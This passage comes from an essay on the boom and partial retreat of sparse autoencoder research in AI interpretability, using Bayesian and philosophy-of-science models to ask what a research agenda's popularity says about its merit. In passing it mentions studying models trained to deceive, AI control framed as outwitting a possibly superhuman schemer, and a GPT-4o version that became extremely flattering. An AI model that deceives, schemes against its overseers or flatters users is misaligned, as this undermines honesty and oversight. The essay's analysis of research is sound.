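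The distinction calls for caution, because Peng and colleagues drew it after the results were in and Movva had led the headline study. Some of the negative results also involved something close to discovery. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a latent for punctuation revealed that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop, while the human ones tended to end in a space. Nobody had been looking for this flaw, but when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over a large collection of text, it responded most strongly to punctuation and would have led them to the same finding. The case of mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset was similar. Both times, the researchers found the problem using an SAE before they thought of checking a probe, so SAEs may have made the discoveries easier without being necessary.

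*Position* also acknowledges that some researchers consider known concepts more important than undiscovered ones. Someone who wants to block requests for help with weapons, for example, knows what to look for. Even if SAEs are good at discovery, that justifies a smaller agenda than the hopes of 2024 did.

### Four different reactions

Google DeepMind's team changed direction most openly. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models. They wrote that in future work on SAEs, researchers should study the method's limitations instead of trying to improve reconstruction. The team's pragmatic approach of late 2025 put much less emphasis on any single technique.

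In its March post, the team kept SAEs as one tool among several, and in December 2025 Nanda co-wrote a paper on using them to analyse text data. SAEs had done best at this kind of discovery, so he seems to have chosen his projects according to the evidence, both when it counted against SAEs and when it favoured them.

Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on the Pythia models, also moved away from SAEs. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group gave them up because of what its members had come to believe about how transformers represent concepts. They began to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations, aiming to split the network itself into parts that each do one job. Losing to a linear probe would not have forced this change, so the change is evidence that at least one group was judging SAEs by its original scientific aims and not only by their popularity.

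Anthropic stayed closer to its earlier work. For the study of the rhyming couplet, its researchers used transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. Instead of rebuilding the activation x that it reads, a transcoder predicts y, the output of a later part of the network. In the simplest version, the loss is:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

A transcoder has the same penalty on its code as an SAE, but it imitates a step of the model's computation, so researchers can use it to trace how some concepts lead to others. Anthropic added techniques for simplifying these traces and checking them with edits. Smith and colleagues had included transcoders among the methods they thought unlikely to transform the field, so the two companies read similar evidence differently. Anthropic had more successes of its own, but it had also promoted the method more heavily, and either could explain why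 it continued. It also pursued other approaches, including Cunningham's experiments with probes.

The clearest accounts of these groups' choices date from 2025, so outsiders cannot easily tell how any of them divides its time in late 2026.

University researchers kept publishing, and Lamsiyah and colleagues' selection already includes more SAE studies from 2026 than from all of 2025. Public money continued to support the work. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) acknowledges grants from the Volkswagen Foundation, the German Research Foundation and the European Union. Grants often run for years and cover broad topics, so funders may have committed this money before the negative results or without SAEs in mind. Some of the new papers, such as Korznikov and colleagues' study, are critical of SAEs but still count as SAE papers.

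### Whether the retreat followed the evidence

DeepMind's reaction is the best sign that evidence mattered. The team had invested heavily in Gemma Scope, its leader was one of the method's best-known advocates, and rivalry gave it another reason to carry on. It still cut back after negative results from a test it had designed itself. But this is only one team, and people who joined the agenda later may not have been as responsive to evidence.

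The timing suggests that many researchers did not weigh each negative result as it appeared. In autumn 2024, SAE latents did worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographical facts in one study, and SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge in another. The studies by Heap, Kantamneni and their colleagues followed in January and February 2025. Yet Garriga-Alonso placed the turning point at DeepMind's announcement in March. Opinion should have shifted more gradually if researchers had been responding to each result.

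Nanda had worded the announcement provocatively to have this effect, and the forum's editors then made it more prominent. The editor who promoted it praised it for reporting both the negative results and the deeper shift they had prompted.

There were also good reasons to take the post more seriously than earlier papers. It collected several negative results, so readers who had missed them could learn about them all at once. And the team had invested so much in SAEs that it had a strong incentive to defend them, which made its disappointment more credible than a long-standing critic's. The post also came only weeks after the studies of January and February, so Garriga-Alonso may have credited it with a change that was already under way.

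The claims people repeated afterwards are harder to defend. Smith and colleagues had written that SAEs were not useless and that others should still work on them. People who rejected SAEs outright, which Garriga-Alonso called an overcorrection, left this out. He was hopeful about SAEs himself and was describing conversations, not a survey. If he was right, the announcement lost its qualifications as it spread, just as Anthropic's more exciting claims had lost theirs a year earlier. That would fit the cascade model.

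The continued publication of SAE papers does not by itself show copying or inertia. Many papers from 2025 began before the negative results, but by October 2026 researchers had had 19 months to start and finish new projects after DeepMind's post. Some had good reason to continue, because discovery remained promising. Others may have continued because they already had the software and training. The spread of SAEs to images, speech and other non-text data could be a sensible search for settings where nobody knows the concepts in advance, or a way of repeating a familiar project on new material. Counting papers cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but checking whether each study compared its SAE with the best simple method available could help.

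## What the size of an agenda says about its merit

Newcomers choosing a topic, funders choosing between grants and officials choosing whom to believe may know little about a research agenda except that many people work on it. How much this should count in the agenda's favor depends on how often useless methods also attract many researchers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can quantify this.

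### Growth as evidence

Suppose that 20% of new methods are valuable for the purpose in question, and that 80% of valuable methods grow. Write V for "valuable" and G for "grows". The chance that a method is valuable, once an observer has seen it grow, is:

P(V | G) = P(V) × P(G | V) ÷ [P(V) × P(G | V) + P(not V) × P(G | not V)]

If only 10% of useless methods grow, this gives:

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 = 67%

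If half of the useless methods grow, it gives:

0.2 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 ÷ 0.56 = 29%

An equally large following more than triples the estimate in one field but raises it by less than half in the other. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has counted how many useless alignment methods became popular.

An observer who learns why a method grew can make a better estimate than either figure. Suppose that free tools or an admired advocate make half of all methods grow regardless of merit. Without such help, 60% of valuable methods grow because of their results, and useless ones don't grow. Then 80% of valuable methods grow (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 50% of useless ones do, as in the calculation that gave 29%. If the observer discovers that a particular method had help, its growth is no evidence of value, because it would have grown anyway, and the estimate returns to 20%.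 If the method had no help, its growth proves its value in this simple model. Real drivers make growth more likely but don't guarantee it, and dictionary learning had several of them by the summer of 2024. A funder should therefore have given the many researchers who took it up then less weight than the few teams that did so in 2023.

Staying small is also evidence about a method's merit, but it is not conclusive. If half of useless methods stay small and only 20% of valuable ones do, a method's failure to grow lowers the estimated chance that it is valuable from 20% to 9%. The 2021 dictionary for BERT did not start a wave of work, yet three years later three leading companies thought the idea worth a large trial.

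### How many opinions a crowd contains

People who read the same posts and learned from the same mentors tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them working on a method is weaker evidence of its merit than a hundred independent judgments would be.

Suppose that each of n researchers judges a method, and that their errors have variance v, a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the average of all n judgements has a variance of only v/n. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones, the variance of the average is v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Setting this equal to the variance for some number of independent judges gives the effective number of judges:

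n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, 100 people with ρ = 0.3 are worth about three independent voters (100 ÷ 30.7). Adding another 900 people raises the number only from 3.26 to 3.33, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that even with a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) already called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

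The 0.3 is also illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among alignment researchers, but the true value is unlikely to be zero. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of how to combine human and machine decisions, cites several earlier studies for the point that people who decide separately still tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways.

The formula does not settle how often a majority is right, because that depends on how the correlation arises. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which everyone copies a single judgement with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Let that probability be 0.3, and let each of 101 people be right 60% of the time. An independent majority would be right 98% of the time, so the chance that this majority is right is:

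0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 98% ≈ 87%

*Odds Law* uses a different model, in which each person's impression is always part shared and part private. With a similar correlation, the majority is right only about two-thirds of the time, hardly better than the 65% for a majority of three independent people. This model probably better describes researchers who have all seen the same demonstration and then run small experiments of their own.

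Three independent opinions are still some evidence of merit. Suppose that well-calibrated experts start from even odds and each arrive at odds of 2 to 1 in a method's favour. By the rule in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), a hundred of them with a correlation of 0.3 count as 3.26 independent experts, so together they would justify odds of 2 to the power 3.26, or about 10 to 1. But this assumes that all hundred have formed a view of the method's merit, and a student who took the project a supervisor had available may not have.

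### Kitcher's case for ambition

An agenda can be both valuable and too large. Some philosophers have argued that scientists' self-interest helps prevent this. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the better method, nobody tries guesswork, and the community fails whenever only guesswork would have succeeded.

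Kitcher let a method's chance of success with n people be p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed. Take 100 chemists, k = 0.1, and values of p of 0.5 for X-rays and 0.25 for guesswork. If everyone uses X-rays, the community succeeds 50% of the time. The best number to put on X-rays is:

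n = (100k + ln 0.5 − ln 0.25) ÷ 2k = (10 + 0.69) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 53

With 53 people on X-rays and 47 on guesswork, the chance of success rises to 75%.

Now suppose the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With all 100 on X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance. A chemist who switches to guesswork alone has a 2.4% chance, so chemists will switch until nobody can gain by moving. That leaves 68 on X-rays and 32 on guesswork, and the community succeeds 74% of the time, which is almost as often as with a perfect planner and much more often than with the high-minded chemists.

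This breaks down when a method needs many people before it makes progress, a case for which Kitcher gave a second formula. If guesswork needs 30 people to reach its full 25% chance of success, someone who switches to it alone has less than a 0.1% chance of the prize, so everyone stays with X-rays. His remedy was for laboratories to switch as groups. With these numbers, eight people who switched together would each be slightly better off. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something similar when it cut back on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025, as did Redwood Research when it left interpretability for AI control.

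These chemists win nothing unless their method works, so each one's expected reward falls as more people choose the same method. But an alignment researcher who published an SAE paper in 2024 got credit for it whether or not SAEs turned out to be useful, and having more people in the area meant more readers, collaborators and job openings. Such rewards draw researchers to agendas that are already popular. Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, while the Anthropic team said in 2023 that it had found no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

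Institutions can help spread researchers across methods when individual ambition fails to. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argued that this spread does not depend only on individual incentives, and that moving scientists from one method to another is hard enough that well-planned training is important. The fellowship programme MATS acted on much the same idea when it reduced interpretability's share of its places after early 2024.

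### When researchers share results too quickly

Another worry about concentration is that researchers in a closely connected field may reach a conclusion too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, describes four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and only the two who favour it try it. The new treatment is better, but both get misleading results. Each result is one and a half times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

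When everyone hears both results, the four estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again, and the group never learns of its mistake. If each result has a 40% chance of being misleading, both are misleading 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

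Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

The benefit of limited communication is fragile. Zollman had compared treatments that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are very hard to tell apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of success rates, group sizes and amounts of data. Limited communication helped only when there were few researchers, each round produced little data and the two options were nearly equal. In easier problems it only slowed researchers down. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman says that the value of diversity depends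 critically on how hard the problem is. He also reports laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about one another.

In Zollman's model, a group cannot get stuck on an inferior new treatment, because using it keeps producing evidence about it, but the group can wrongly abandon a good one. Applied to dictionary learning, the model implies that the rush into SAEs in 2024 was less dangerous than the sudden disillusion of 2025, when one widely read announcement seems to have changed many minds at once. But the rush could correct itself only if the work produced evidence about usefulness, and an SAE paper without a strong baseline produced very little. SAEs and probes also performed very differently on harmful requests, so this was one of the easy problems in which faster sharing helps. The field would have gained from hearing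 sooner how well simple methods had done at MATS in 2023.

Kitcher's article supports having a minority work on an unpopular idea even when the majority is right to doubt it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. By the same reasoning, some researchers should have worked on probes in 2024, and some should keep working on SAEs now.

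Concentration also has benefits that these models mostly leave out. Researchers who share a method can share software, tests and the cost of expensive equipment. Both supporters and critics of SAEs used Gemma Scope, for example. Some methods also need so many people that splitting the field would leave every method short of researchers. In Kitcher's second formula, if a method needs at least the whole community to reach its full chance of success, the best plan is to put everyone on the more promising one. Dictionary learning did not need that many people, since small teams with free SAEs ran the most informative tests. A field can get most of the benefits of shared tools without most of its people studying the same method.

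### Is mechanistic interpretability too popular?

Neel Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability attracts more people than it would if the field divided its researchers efficiently. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that people should expect it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" because it is a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so absorbing that technically minded people neglect other things for it. It also took few resources to start and had better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. Several of its researchers were good at marketing, unlike most AI safety researchers. Nanda said people could present AI control as a contest of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer, but rarely did. He thought this bias led to "systematic bad resource allocation", although it also drew in people who would otherwise not have worked on safety, perhaps including himself.

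Nanda did not want the field to cut its investment in interpretability drastically, and he thought every area of AI safety should have more people. He said separately that too large a fraction of researchers was trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He gave good reasons to expect crowding, but his argument lacks an estimate of what one more researcher would achieve in interpretability compared with another area. The argument is more credible because he runs an interpretability team and used the same interview to invite applications from new scholars.

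Nanda himself made the best reply, which is that researchers are not interchangeable. He said he would be much less effective in another area, because short feedback loops motivate him and he finds the problems beautiful. If someone would do three times as much good work in interpretability as in AI control, a move would be justified only if the same amount of control research were more than three times as valuable. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, doubted that many people aged 19 or 20 are so much better suited to one field than to a neighbouring one. Nanda admitted that he had no experimental data, but thought the best junior researchers were far ahead of decent ones, and that their exceptional ability might not transfer between fields. He added that a shortage of mentors often limits an area's growth more than a shortage of applicants does. In that case, another applicant may raise the standard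 of the people selected without enlarging the area.

Others would like interpretability to recruit more people. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford argued that outsiders had also dismissed neural networks and reinforcement learning before each became central to AI. But he conceded that interpretability still had no clear success in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour. The company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions and, as far as the public knows, didn't need to find the circuit responsible. Potts advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, which supports interpretability as a science but does little to rebut Nanda's claim about alignment work.

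Personal fit is a good reason for a committed researcher to stay, but it doesn't help someone who would be equally happy elsewhere decide. Nanda advised such people to choose a more neglected area. He also warned that it is very easy to learn only about mechanistic interpretability, conclude that it is amazing and never consider anything else. Newcomers who feel sure of their fit should therefore try at least one other area before relying on that feeling.

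### Signs that separate merit from momentum

An outsider who cannot judge the technical work can still look for features that are more common in useful methods than in merely fashionable ones.

Repeated use by people outside an agenda is good evidence of its merit, because a biologist or a company's security team has a job to do and loses nothing by dropping a tool that fails. A student who downloads a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to write about SAEs doesn't count. At the end of 2024, dictionary learning had little documented outside use. There seems to be no well-documented case from that year of an outside group relying on an SAE for practical work, and even Anthropic had no commercial application for interpretability yet. This was weak evidence against the method, because even a very useful method may have no outside users a year after its first full papers.

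A single fair test against a strong baseline is better evidence of a method's merit than the growth of its agenda. Suppose that 60% of valuable methods would beat the best simple alternative in such a test, and that 5% of useless ones would do so by luck. In a field where half of useless methods grow, growth alone justified a 29% estimate that a method is valuable. A win would raise that estimate to 83%, and a loss would lower it to 14%.

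Hardly any such tests existed in 2024, because detailed comparisons with probes came only in 2025. Nanda noticed that very few people excited by Golden Gate Claude asked him why Anthropic could not have used a written instruction instead. He thought an instruction probably could not have quite reproduced the effect, but admirers who never asked had no way of knowing that. He also cautioned that techniques that become excellent often start out much worse than alternatives people have spent years on. Losing such a comparison should count less against a new method, provided its results on the task are improving.

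Outsiders can also check whether a method's advocates have said in advance what would change their minds. Advocates who expect a method to work risk little by naming a test it should pass, and naming one makes it hard to redefine success later. In 2024, no leading advocate of SAEs seems to have publicly named a result that would make them give up. Olah and Anthropic warned that the work was preliminary and might fail, but such general warnings are compatible with any outcome. The most specific list of predictions that year came from a critic, Stephen Casper. Google DeepMind's team did not describe what it would have counted as a good sign until it published its negative results in March 2025.

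Newcomers' reasons for joining are harder to observe, though an outsider can ask. Someone who can name the result that persuaded them, and another agenda they considered and rejected, has probably judged the agenda for themselves. Joining because of a fascinating problem, a friendly supervisor or a good tutorial can be sensible, but it is little evidence about the method. For 2024 there seems to be only scattered testimony, mostly from Nanda and Garriga-Alonso, and it suggests that fascination, mentoring and excitement mattered more than particular results.

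A training programme could collect much better evidence with almost no extra work by asking applicants how likely they think a method is to beat a named baseline by a certain date. It would ask them before they meet a mentor or one another, and again when they finish. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much the programme had changed their views. Once the date arrived, the first set would also show how correlated newcomers' errors are.

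A funder who looked for these signs in December 2024 could have paid for the missing baseline test, but could not have created outside users or found out people's original motives. Kantamneni, Engels and their colleagues published such a test two months later, using SAEs that anyone could download for free.
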